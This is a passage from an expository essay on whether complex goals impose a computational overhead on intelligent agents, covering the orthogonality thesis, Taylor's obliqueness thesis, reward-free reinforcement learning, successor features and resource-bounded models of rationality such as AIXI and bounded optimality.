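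In another proposal, he connects a human-level AI with goal $G$ to an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. The AI asks what each possible action would lead to and picks the one that best achieves $G$. Together, the two parts make a superintelligent agent with goal $G$, but the human-level part could slow it down badly. In a year, the AI could compare about 31 million actions if it took a second to read off the number of paperclips for each, but fewer than 9,000 if it took an hour to judge a description of people's lives. It could ask the Oracle to judge the outcomes too, but the Oracle would then have to do that computation.

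Armstrong restricts his thesis to goals "of feasible complexity", so he concedes that complexity can limit intelligence, but he doesn't say how complex a goal must be before it does. He excludes goals whose complexity becomes crippling, and his figures are only illustrations. The check that takes twenty years in the published paper took five in the draft. If "feasible" just means "not crippling", the restricted thesis is close to a tautology, because it amounts to the claim that an agent can be highly intelligent with any goal that doesn't prevent it from being so.

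A commenter on the draft suggested a more substantive version, called the Upscalability thesis, which states that if an agent with goal $G$ is possible, then a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. A complex goal would then need a machine of some minimum size, but would not limit intelligence above that size. This is plausible for storage, given the example of the one-gigabyte goal, but the more intelligent agent could still spend half its computation on scoring without contradicting the thesis.

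Armstrong may have conceded more than he needed to, because an agent that takes twenty years to check its goal is helpless only if it has to check often. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, it could start a check and spend the twenty years building power stations and doing science, which would be useful for almost any goal. But it might meanwhile destroy something the goal turns out to value. It would have to leave a cathedral's bells alone until it had its answer, whereas a paperclip agent knows straight away that it can melt them down for metal.

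## The case that goals and intelligence do not separate in a bounded agent

Both sides have so far compared the number of steps an agent spends scoring outcomes with the number it spends on everything else. That comparison only makes sense if a separate part of the agent does the scoring. A person deciding whether to move to another city doesn't seem to forecast each possible life in full and then rate it as a separate step. If capable machines mix forecasting and rating in a similar way, there may be no definite number of scoring steps.

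Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organisation, defended a view of this kind in 2024. She calls it the obliqueness thesis because it lies between two others. Strong orthogonality treats goals and intelligence as independent, while what she calls the diagonality thesis holds that all agents' final goals converge as they become more intelligent. Taylor rejects both. She thinks that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without giving every agent the same ones, and that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and goals that stay fixed. She accepts that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, so she is mainly arguing against strong orthogonality. She guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, but admits that she isn't sure what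 this number measures.

### Whether weak agents have utility functions

No physical agent can maximise expected utility exactly in a complicated environment, so Taylor infers that a weak agent's preferences may not form a utility function. A more intelligent agent's preferences probably come closer to forming one, because inconsistent preferences make an agent easy to exploit. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap the agent's tea for cocoa, the cocoa for coffee and the coffee for tea, charging a penny each time. The agent ends up with the tea it started with and three pence less. Taylor argues that if more intelligent agents tend to have more orderly preferences, intelligence and values are not independent.

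One commenter asked why a bounded agent's goals had to be tractable, since people constantly want things they can't achieve. Taylor replied that she meant instead that an animal with too simple a brain to be social won't have a social animal's values, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty. As the commenter then observed, this is about whether an agent can understand a goal, not whether it can work out how to achieve it. Like Bostrom's remarks on very unintelligent systems, Taylor's point implies that some goals require a minimum level of intelligence, but it doesn't show that those goals slow down an agent above the minimum.

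An agent can also have an exact utility function and maximise it badly. A chess program can contain an exact rule for who has won, even though it can't compute the best move in most positions. Some systems have only what Armstrong calls a descriptive utility function, which is an observer's summary of their choices. Taylor's argument applies better to these systems because the summary fits better as their choices become more consistent.

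### Trading beliefs against values

Taylor also argues that an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. Abram Demski, in *Probability is real and value is complex*, gives an example that makes this easy to check. An agent has to take a left or a right path without knowing which of two equally likely worlds it is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a rich and generous city, worth +1, and the right path leads to bandit country, worth −1. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp, worth −0.5, and the right path to a pleasant village, worth +0.5. The expected utilities are

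$$\text{left: } \tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-0.5)=0.25 \qquad \text{right: } \tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(0.5)=-0.25$$

so the agent goes left.

Now double the weight on Left World, so that the weights are 1 and ½. Dividing both by their total, 1.5, turns them back into probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓. Then halve the two utilities in Left World:

$$\text{left: } \tfrac23(0.5)+\tfrac13(-0.5)=\tfrac16 \qquad \text{right: } \tfrac23(-0.5)+\tfrac13(0.5)=-\tfrac16$$

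The doubling and the halving cancel out, and dividing by 1.5 leaves both totals at two thirds of what they were, so the agent still goes left. This works for any number of worlds and actions, so nobody who saw only the agent's choices could tell the two descriptions apart.

Taylor thinks beliefs are probably not independent of intelligence. She doubts that values are independent of intelligence either, if we can move content from beliefs to values without changing what an agent does. She adds that we could describe all agents as having the same utility function, "maximise the quantity U", and different beliefs about what increases U. On that description, the agent that judges lives does almost all its judging when it predicts rather than when it scores.

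The overhead remains even if the division between prediction steps and scoring steps is arbitrary. In the model of an agent comparing power stations, the number of options depended on $p+s$, the total steps for prediction and scoring, which doesn't change if we relabel scoring steps as prediction steps. We can still give two agents the same hardware and see which is better at metallurgy, even if we can't say which part of the slower agent causes the difference.

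Demski acknowledges that some axioms for rational choice rule out the trade, including those of the statistician Leonard Savage, though he thinks they do so by cheating. Savage's axioms imply that an outcome has the same value in whichever world it occurs, but after the trade, a cup of tea that the agent could drink in either world would be worth half as much in Left World. One of Demski's commenters prefers the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who based probability on the consistency of beliefs before bringing in preferences. If the agent makes the journey many times and sets its probabilities by how often it finds itself in each world, they will settle near a half. Halving the utilities in Left World would then make the agent indifferent between the paths, so the change would no longer leave its preferences as they were.

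Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from intractability. Demski draws a different conclusion from the mathematics, which supports the third position more directly. He suggests that an agent can have an expected value for every event without having a utility function that produces those values. He observes that people find it fairly easy to compare getting a job with not getting it, but almost impossible to compare two complete descriptions of the world. An agent that worked this way would never score a fully described outcome, so there would be no scoring time to measure. It would still need computation to form and revise its expected values, and might need more if it cared about more things.

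Taylor's model of a bounded reasoner is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It sets these probabilities through a simulated market in which a growing number of programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets as it finds proofs. For statements that can never be settled, the probabilities can end up at different values depending on how the algorithm was set up, which Taylor takes as evidence against diagonality. But the algorithm also revises these probabilities to make them consistent with one another, and it is hard to know in advance which statements can't be settled. She concludes that logical induction doesn't separate into beliefs that converge and values that stay fixed. If a programmer added a symbol for utility, the algorithm would keep revising its estimates of utility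 too.

A commenter replied that strong orthogonality already allows for this. If an agent's best action depends on a statement that nobody can settle, the difficulty comes from the goal, and an agent paid to pursue the same goal would face it too. Revising an estimate of a utility is also different from changing the goal. An agent with the rule "score 1 if White can force a win" will change its mind about many positions while the rule stays the same. Taylor's argument is stronger when the goal is incompletely defined, because the agent then has to fill in part of the goal through further reasoning.

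### Goals stated in concepts that change

A utility function has to refer to something, such as paperclips or people, but an agent may describe the world in different terms as it becomes more intelligent. Taylor argues that this ties an agent's goals to its intelligence. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a goal about air, set when people thought air was a basic substance. We now know that air is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. An agent with this goal has to decide whether a slightly different mixture counts as air, or the same mixture at a much higher pressure. If it decides each case arbitrarily, its goal becomes a long list of separate decisions. Ngo also gives the example of wanting to reach the edge of the earth. To state that goal accurately today, an agent would have to describe a world with different physics. A goal can therefore become more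 complex simply because the agent has learned more.

Wei Dai, who has written about this problem, suggested that there may be a general procedure for carrying goals from one set of concepts to another. He thought the lack of a satisfactory solution so far was very weak evidence that none exists. Taylor replied that new physical theories have not preserved the old concepts exactly, so a translation has to distort something. We could look for the translation that distorts least, but we would need a measure of distortion, and she thinks choosing that measure is more a matter of preference than of rationality.

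Even if she is right, translating a goal may not take much of an agent's time. The agent has to do it when its theories change, and can use the translated rule until they change again. People who learned what air is made of still opened windows for fresh air. A very capable agent could have more trouble than people do because, as Ngo points out, an agent that optimises hard will seek out edge cases its existing concepts don't cover.

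Another connection between goals and intelligence might make complex goals *easier* to have. Taylor notes that a goal takes less space to describe if it reuses machinery the agent already has. If $M$ is the program that makes the agent intelligent, then the length of the whole agent is roughly

$$K(M,U)\approx K(M)+K(U\mid M)$$

where $K$ is description length and $K(U\mid M)$ is the number of extra bits it takes to state the goal once $M$ is available. Taylor reads strong orthogonality as implying that the whole is about as long as the program for intelligence plus the program for the goal on its own, $K(M)+K(U)$. Shared machinery makes it shorter, so some goals suit an agent better than others.

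For example, an agent that predicts people with a detailed model of human psychology might state the goal of relieving pain by referring to one part of that model, whereas an agent that knows only about wire would first have to add the whole model. The paperclip agent may need a model of people anyway, to foresee strikes and elections. If so, the goal of human welfare would add much less to its program than the goal's description length suggests. This weakens the case that complex goals reduce capability, although a short reference to a slow model still takes a long time to evaluate. It does not refute the claim that a suitable agent exists for each goal, because designers could choose machinery that suits the goal.

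### Whether smarter agents drift towards simple goals

Ngo presents an argument that greater intelligence would tend to make an agent's goals simpler. He describes it as his reconstruction of Yudkowsky's ideas and doesn't claim to endorse it. Intelligence involves finding patterns, and a pattern lets an agent represent the world more briefly, as a physical law can replace a long table of measurements. The agent also represents its goals, so if becoming more intelligent compresses all of its representations, its goals will become simpler too.

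Ngo expects the simplest goals to be ones an agent can evaluate by adding up scores for many separate parts, without considering how the parts interact. He also expects them to apply very widely, because a limit such as "in this room" requires a definition of a room. Filling the universe with copies of one tiny molecular pattern would be such a goal. Ngo compares it to extreme hedonic utilitarianism, whose supporters value only pleasure and talk of filling the universe with whatever arrangement of matter best produces it.

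If he is right, complex goals would be rare among highly intelligent agents even if such goals did not reduce an agent's abilities, because the agents would have started with complex goals and lost them as they became more intelligent. Finding that capable machines tend to have simple goals would therefore not prove that complex goals make machines less capable.

The best objection in the comments is that a goal can get a shorter description without becoming simpler. Suppose a machine has to pick a number from 1 to 10 and stores its goal as the list 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. After learning some arithmetic, it can store the goal as "an even number", which takes fewer bits, but it will still accept the same numbers. Ngo answered that translating a goal into new concepts is often less exact than this. An agent that had wanted to reach the edge of the earth might decide that going into space was the most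 natural substitute, and many different old goals could turn into the same few new ones. Another commenter observed that smarter creatures also represent things that simpler ones can't. A dog's goals seem more complex than those of a single-celled paramecium, and a person's more complex than a dog's.

Ngo later revised the premise about compression, because very compressed knowledge is slow to use. He imagines a park ranger who learns the theory of evolution and could then forget many facts about her animals and derive them again, but it is quicker to remember them. The theory organises her knowledge without making it smaller. Ngo now expects intelligence to organise an agent's goals around simple principles in the same way, since an agent with many conflicting goals and no way to rank them will struggle to act coherently. But the need for coherence does not favour short goals over long ones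 if the agent can rank outcomes. Pressure to save space would also be weak in the system Christiano imagined, where the goal takes up one billionth of the storage.

### Habits that contain the goal

The most practical version of the third position concerns how engineers build agents. *Orthogonality is expensive* starts with planning programs that keep the reward function, which ranks the results of actions, separate from the rest of the program, so an engineer can replace it without changing anything else. Such a program needs a lot of computation because it has to plan afresh for every decision.

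Many machine learning systems avoid this by in effect planning in advance. During training, a neural network learns to go straight from what it observes to an action, or to an estimate of each action's value. Researchers call this amortised optimisation, because the computation done in training is spread over all the later decisions. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts it with direct optimisation, in which the system searches over actions when it has to decide. The trained network acts quickly, but what it has learned depends on the reward it was trained on, so it may do very badly under a different one.

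Suppose planning from scratch takes a billion steps per decision, while a trained network takes a million steps per decision after $10^{15}$ steps of training. The network needs about a million decisions to save as much computation as its training used. If the agent's goal changed every thousand decisions and the network had to be retrained each time, planning from scratch would take only a thousandth as much computation as the training alone.

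Such an agent doesn't need to evaluate its utility function when it acts. If training involves a billion scored attempts and a complex goal adds 100,000 steps to the scoring of each, training takes 10% longer. The finished network is no slower if a network of the same size can learn the more complex behaviour. If the behaviour requires a larger network, every action will take longer, but nobody could tell from the running time how much of the delay was due to the goal.

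Specialisation can also affect what an agent knows. An agent trained only on reward may learn nothing about the world except what helps it earn that reward. For instance, a robot that delivers parcels might never learn to notice whether the plants it passes are dry. If its owner later wants it to water them, it won't have learned how to tell which ones need it. *Orthogonality is expensive* concludes that a fully flexible agent must keep learning things that are useful only for other possible goals. On this view, real systems make different compromises between flexibility and efficiency.

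The best reply in the comments on *Orthogonality is expensive* is that the orthogonality thesis doesn't require agents with different goals to be identical except for a small piece of data labelled "goals". The commenter still agreed with the main substance of the post. With equal computing power, one agent will learn more about metallurgy and another more about prime numbers, because their goals give them reasons to learn different things. This difference in capability comes from the *content* of the goals. It doesn't show that complex goals are worse, since a very simple goal about prime numbers would also leave an agent ignorant of metallurgy.

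Another commenter suggested that foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, have a limited ability to switch goals while running. They can pursue a wide range of goals that people plausibly have, because their training data covers those goals. An agent can also combine habits with planning. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) studies how an agent can learn when to act from a trained policy and when to stop and plan. If such an agent changed its goal, it might keep the habits that still worked, such as walking or gripping, and plan only where the new goal required something different.

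### Experience that serves many goals

Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out how much extra experience an agent needs if it doesn't know its goal while it learns. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides learning into two phases. The agent first explores without seeing any rewards, then receives reward functions and has to find good policies for them without exploring further. In the version in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), a reward function gives each action in each state a number between 0 and 1.

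If the world has $S$ states, $A$ actions and attempts of $H$ steps each, the 2020 algorithm needs about

$$\frac{S^2A\cdot\mathrm{poly}(H)}{\epsilon^2}$$

attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\mathrm{poly}(H)$ is some polynomial in $H$. Its policies then fall short of the best possible by at most $\epsilon$, for any number of reward functions. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improves on this figure. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives a billion attempts times the factor for $H$. The original paper leaves open whether $S$ could replace $S^2$ for an agent that has to prepare for only one reward function, fixed in advance but hidden while it explores. That would reduce the billion to a million. Preparing for every goal might therefore take up to a thousand times as much experience in this example.

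The number of attempts doesn't depend on how complex the reward function is. A table of arbitrary scores needs no more exploration than a rule that rewards a single state. The agent must still plan for each goal, but in a small world this planning can easily take more computation than the scoring. If attempts last 20 steps, a standard planning method called value iteration takes about $20\times1{,}000^2\times10$, or 200 million, operations in this world. The agent has to score 10,000 combinations of state and action, so scoring would take as long as planning only if each score took 20,000 operations.

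The real world has far too many states to list, so agents must describe them with a smaller number of features. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) assumes that the way the world changes depends linearly on $d$ features. An agent planning over $H$ steps can then prepare for any reward function, to within an error of $\epsilon$, with about $H^5d^2/\epsilon^2$ attempts, and no algorithm can do it with fewer than about $H^2d/\epsilon^2$. The result depends heavily on the linearity assumption. If linearity holds only for the values of the best actions, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with $H$. If it doubled with each step, a 50-step plan would require about $10^{15}$ attempts.

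Successor features reduce the work of adapting to a new goal by restricting which goals the agent can have. *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019) explains the method as a way to separate how the world behaves from what it rewards. The reward has to be a weighted sum of features, $r=\phi^\top w$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $w$ says how much each one counts. For each policy $\pi$ it has learned, the agent stores $\psi^\pi$, the total of each feature it expects from following that policy, with later amounts usually counting for less. The value of the policy under a new goal is then

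$$q_w^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

Suppose the robot has one policy that delivers three parcels and uses eight units of battery, and another that waters five plants and uses four. If a parcel is worth 10, a plant 0 and a unit of battery −1, the delivery policy scores 22 and the watering policy −4. If the owner changes the values to 1 for a parcel and 4 for a plant, the scores become −5 and 16. The robot can switch to watering after a few multiplications, without learning anything new. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) notes that the same stored totals can be used to evaluate a policy under any reward function of this form.

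The agent can also combine its policies by choosing, at each moment, the action that looks best under any of them. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a result formalising the idea that an agent should do well on a new task if it has seen a similar one. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to some goals that are not exact weighted sums of the features, and reports that the agent finds good policies for unseen tasks almost immediately. The agent may still do badly if none of its stored policies is useful for the new goal.

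These methods let an agent learn about the world once and use that knowledge for many goals, which counts against the claim that goals and knowledge are always inseparable. But a complex goal can require more work if its parts interact. If the value of freedom depends on health, the agent needs a feature for the combination as well as one for each. With 100 basic features, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. An agent that cared about all these combinations would have to predict each one for every policy it stored.

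## Arguments for and against resource-bounded models of agency

How much a complex goal slows an agent down depends partly on the model of agency we use. Expected-utility theory leaves out the time it takes to work out a utility. Some other models count that time against the agent, while others rate a finished program by its results, whether or not it works out any utilities. Two people could therefore agree on everything the life-judging agent does and still disagree about its overhead.

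### Agents that think for free

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) calls an agent perfectly rational if at every instant it takes the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent would take the same action at the same moment even if its utility function took a million times as long to compute.

They contrast this with calculative rationality, in which an agent eventually finds the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line to the end has this property, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long and will lose on time because it ignores its clock.

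AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter, extends perfect rationality to an agent that doesn't know what kind of world it is in. It gives every computable environment a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the environment's description in bits, so a description ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. It then picks the policy with the highest expected total reward. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that this ideal policy doesn't account for the agent's own computation, although even an environment with a short description can take a lot of computation to predict.

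A complex goal can still slow AIXI's learning. Its rewards come from outside, so the rule that sets them is part of the environment it has to learn. If that rule takes a thousand more bits to describe, AIXI gives the true environment a much lower initial weight and may need more experience to predict its rewards well.

AIXI-tl considers only programs of up to $l$ bits and gives each at most $t$ steps per cycle of observation and action. There are roughly $2^l$ such programs, so running them all takes about $t2^l$ steps per cycle. With $l = 100$ and $t = 1{,}000$, that is about $10^{33}$ steps, whatever the goal. A program that predicts a complicated judge may exceed these limits, and the agent then has to use a worse program. A complex goal can therefore make AIXI-tl less successful without making it slower.

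### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Metareasoning means reasoning about which computations are worth their cost. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a simple version. Instead of looking for the policy $\pi$ with the highest utility, the agent looks for

$$\max_\pi \{U(\pi)-C(\pi)\}$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the cost of evaluating the policy, for example in time or memory. This model includes the cost of scoring explicitly. If a more complex goal makes policies slower to evaluate, $C(\pi)$ goes up.

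However, the agent has to evaluate a policy to find out whether evaluating it was worthwhile. Suppose one policy is worth 10 and the computation needed to evaluate it subtracts 3, while another is worth 8 and its evaluation subtracts 0.5. The second is better after these deductions, by 7.5 to 7. But an agent that evaluates both has already lost 3.5, so it should now take the first, which leaves it with 6.5. It would have done better to evaluate only the second.

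The agent could try to solve this problem by reasoning about it first. Ortega and colleagues write the new objective as

$$U'(\pi)=U(\pi)-C(\pi)$$

and observe that $U'$ is itself a function that costs something to evaluate. If that cost is $C'(\pi)$, the agent should maximise $U'(\pi)-C'(\pi)$ instead, which has a cost of its own, and so on forever. They add that each new problem is typically harder than the one below it. They conclude that an agent can't fully account for its own thinking in this way, although it can still find metareasoning useful.

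If each level took a tenth as long as the one below, even an endless series of extra levels would add only a ninth to the time for the original problem. But if each took twice as long, three extra levels would take 14 times as long as the original problem. Practical programs stop the series with a simple rule, such as a limit on how far a chess program looks ahead. The rule avoids the regress but isn't guaranteed to make the best use of the program's time.

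### Charging for a change of mind

Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by imagining an agent that tries only to maximise $U$ and runs out of resources at a moment it can't foresee. Its choice looks to an observer like a deliberate trade-off between utility and the resources used for thinking, but the agent never has to calculate that trade-off.

They measure the cost of thinking by how much it changes what the agent is likely to do. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the agent would choose option $x$ before thinking, and $P(x)$ the probability afterwards. Its choice probabilities maximise a quantity called free energy:

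$$F[P]=\sum_x P(x)U(x)-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far $P$ has moved from $Q$, and is zero if thinking changes nothing. The resource parameter $\alpha$ sets the exchange rate between utility and information. The best choice probabilities are

$$P(x)=\frac{Q(x)e^{\alpha U(x)}}{\sum_y Q(y)e^{\alpha U(y)}}$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, the agent chooses as it would have done without thinking. As $\alpha$ grows, the agent approaches perfect rationality. A negative $\alpha$ makes it favour options with low utility, which is useful for modelling an opponent.

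The agent can choose with these probabilities without scoring every option. It draws an option at random from $Q$, scores it, and accepts it with probability $e^{\alpha(U(x)-U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws another. Suppose one power station design in ten has utility 1, the rest have utility 0, and the agent doesn't know beforehand which are good. With $\alpha=5$, it scores about 9.4 designs on average and chooses a good one 94% of the time.

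The formula leaves out the time it takes to score a design. In their opening illustration, Ortega and colleagues assume the agent can score any option in a constant number of steps. If drawing and scoring each design took twice as long, the agent could try only about 4.7 designs in the same average time. It would have to lower $\alpha$ to about 2.1 and accept worthless designs more readily, so it would end up with a good one only 47% of the time.

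The theory assumes that $\alpha$ can summarise every limit on the agent's thinking, so it could summarise slow scoring too. But we would first have to work out how much a given utility function lowers $\alpha$, which the formula doesn't specify.

### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian propose a standard called bounded optimality, which applies to the agent's whole program instead of to single actions or decisions about how long to think. A machine $M$ can run any program $l$ in its language $\mathcal{L}_M$. The program receives observations and produces actions, including doing nothing while it thinks. Its actions change the environment $E$, and the utility function scores the whole history that results:

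$$V(l,M,E)=U(\text{effects}(\text{Agent}(l,M),E))$$

Here $\text{Agent}(l,M)$ is the behaviour that the program produces on the machine, and "effects" stands for the resulting history. If the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ is the average over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, weighted by their probabilities. A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest value:

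$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

This definition needs no separate penalty for computation time, because a program that runs for too long acts too late and gets a lower score. It also avoids the regress, because the best program doesn't have to determine that it is the best. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits. The memory could hold any one of about $2^{67\text{ million}}$ programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament conditions.

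Their main example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It can run several procedures in turn, and when time runs out it uses the answer from the best one it has finished. Suppose it has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine always has six seconds, it should run only the five-second procedure.

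If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, the seven-second procedure alone earns $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, because it has only a 30% chance of finishing in time. Running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one earns $0.2\times0.5+0.5\times0.3=0.25$. The five-second procedure alone earns the same amount, and no other sequence earns more.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from, where slower networks were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network, on the same hardware.

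### Programs that never compute their utility function

In bounded optimality, the utility function defines the designer's problem and is not part of the agent. Russell and Subramanian say that some agents may contain an explicit copy of it, but they don't have to. In the simulation, a letter scores 1 if it goes to the right bin and 0 otherwise. The sorter never computes this score, since it would already have to know the right bin. It only needs to run its networks in a good order, which the designer can choose by measuring how often each one succeeds.

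Suppose the postal service adopts a more complex utility function that counts a delayed hospital appointment letter as worse than a delayed catalogue. If all the envelopes look alike, the machine can't act on the difference, and its old program may still be best. If hospitals stamp their envelopes, it may be worth adding a check for the stamp. If each second of delay reduces the value of the sorting by 0.05, a check that takes a fifth of a second reduces it by 0.01, so the designer should add the check if better sorting raises the average value by more than that.

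A bounded-optimal program can ignore any part of a utility function that makes no useful difference to what it does. This supports Yudkowsky's view in cases where many goals require the same work, such as smelting titanium. It supports his view less for a goal such as judging lives, where the details of a situation often change which action is best.

It is also unclear whether such a program has the goal. An observer could say that the mail sorter wants letters to reach the right people, and Armstrong would call this a descriptive utility function. But if the machine received a parcel, which its designer had not planned for, it would have no goal to determine how to handle it. The program that best achieves a designer's goal might even pursue a different goal, which matters when people choose goals for AI systems.

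### Allowing for a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian think that strict bounded optimality may be too demanding to allow many interesting general results. They therefore define a weaker standard by analogy with complexity theory, where researchers ignore constant differences in speed. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every other program $l'$ and every $n>n_0$,

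$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ge V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E})$$

Here $kM$ is a machine $k$ times as fast as $M$, and $V^*$ is the program's lowest value across environments of complexity $n$. Once environments are complex enough, the program needs only a fixed increase in speed to match any other program's worst case.

With this definition, a designer can build one program for many kinds of deadline. The program runs the best procedure for a one-second deadline, then the best for two, four, eight seconds and so on. With the three procedures above, it does nothing for the one-second deadline, runs the two-second procedure twice, and then runs the seven-second procedure. On a machine four times as fast, it produces the 0.2 answer after half a second and the 0.7 answer after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine produces its 0.2 answer after two seconds and its 0.5 answer after seven.

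This weaker standard cannot settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano about small overheads. A program that wasted 90% of its time on scoring could still be asymptotically bounded-optimal, because a machine ten times as fast would make up for it. The standard does distinguish constant overheads from growing ones. If scoring slowed a program by a factor that kept increasing with the complexity of its environment, no fixed increase in speed would be enough.

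### Work-bounded agents

Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes agents that have a limited budget of work and can store what they learn. The work includes reading observations, choosing what to compute, updating beliefs and using stored results. He defines a system's grasp of a task as the levels of performance it can reach at each budget. A system with little grasp can still succeed by doing a lot more work, which he calls grind.

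A fair comparison also has to limit outside help. Sunehag gives the example of a program that searches for a secret string of bits by testing candidates one at a time. A 20-bit string may take about a million tests, but if someone tells the program the first ten bits, it needs at most 1,024.

On this account, the time an agent takes to score an outcome depends on what it has already stored as well as on its utility function. Another of Sunehag's examples shows how large the difference can be. It uses a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if the sum of its value and its right-hand neighbour's is odd, and 0 if it is even. An agent has to score a starting row by what a certain cell will contain after 1,024 steps. Simulating the process takes 524,800 updates.

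When the number of steps is a power of two, the agent can use a shortcut. It can apply the same odd-or-even rule once, to the starting values of the cell and the cell 1,024 places to its right. It only has to scan along the row and combine these two bits. One short program does this for rows of any length, so the shortcut takes up very little memory.

Finding such a shortcut takes work too. Sunehag uses the term acquisition depth for roughly the least work needed to produce a system with a given capability from a given starting point. An agent can reuse the shortcut in many decisions. If it took 50 million steps to find and saved about half a million each time, the agent would recover those steps after about 100 uses. A complex goal might therefore take up much of an agent's time at first and much less later, provided the goal has shortcuts and the same kinds of question keep coming up.

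Researchers could also use grasp to compare the paperclip agent with the agent that judges lives. One system has at least as good a grasp of metallurgy as another if it can reach every level of performance that the other can, with no more work. But some pairs of systems can't be ranked this way, because one may do better with a minute of computing and the other with a day. Sunehag holds the goal fixed when he compares agents, so measuring the overhead of a complex goal would require extending his method to agents with different goals.

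Anyone using a resource-bounded model also has to decide what counts as part of the agent. The work of scoring possible lives counts towards the agent's resource limit if a program inside the agent does it, but not if a panel of human judges does it and sends the agent the score.

### Whether it can be rational to act irrationally

Philosophers have asked whether theories of bounded rationality are coherent. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) discusses a traveller who needs a hotel for a conference. She books the first one she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and serves breakfast. This method seems rational because it saves her a lot of effort. But she might turn down an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely adequate one for nearly $150, and that booking seems irrational. The economist Frank Knight held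 that it is rational to be irrational when thinking takes more effort than it is worth, which sounds like a contradiction.

Thorstad's other paradox is a version of the regress. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement may first have to decide how to make that decision, and before that, how to choose a method for deciding. It is unclear which of these problems she faces, or whether they have a joint solution.

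Herbert Simon, who pioneered the study of bounded rationality, held that behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. The hotel booking would be rational by this standard. Some theorists extend the idea to the regress. They prove that the series of problems converges to a limit, then call a choice rational if the best option in the limit leads to it.

Thorstad objects that Simon's approach excuses too many errors. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. There is evidence that people notice the risk of a mistake, and checking every quick answer would take too much effort. So they may have a sensible policy about when to check, but 10 cents is still an irrational answer.

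Another reply is to lower the standard, so that an action is rational if it is good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote defended this kind of view with the example of a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could have got more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad thinks she has no good reason to turn down the extra money, since she could at least give it to charity. He also thinks a lower standard doesn't stop the regress, because the traveller still has to decide how many stars are enough and may need to deliberate about that.

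Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. A booking is rational only if no other booking has higher expected utility, and a method of choosing is rational only if no other method does, after counting the time and effort each takes. The traveller can then, without contradiction, use a rational method and make an irrational booking. The regress is also less of a threat, because each problem can have its own answer and people may be able to face only the first few.

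This removes the contradiction, but it is less helpful to an engineer who has to divide one machine's time between acting, thinking and deciding how to think. Under bounded optimality, the engineer makes all these choices at once by selecting a whole program. Thorstad's distinction is still useful for complex goals. An agent that uses rough rules to judge lives may be using the best method its hardware allows and still choose worse actions, by its own utility function, than an ideal agent would.

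### Choosing between the models

The main argument for bounded models is that ideal models leave out the computation that a complex goal requires. Russell and Subramanian add that the focus on perfect rationality opened a wide gap between theory and practice in AI, whereas a proof about a bounded-optimal program applies to something an engineer can run.

The bounded models still give different accounts of what happens when a utility function takes longer to compute.

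| Model | Where scoring time appears | Effect of slower scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality and AIXI | Nowhere | None |
| AIXI-tl | In the time limit for each program | The best policies may not fit within the limit |
| Metareasoning | Subtracted from utility | Evaluating a policy is less worthwhile |
| Free energy | Only indirectly, through $\alpha$ | The agent relies more on its prior habits |
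| Bounded optimality | In the running time of programs that score outcomes | None if the best program does no scoring |
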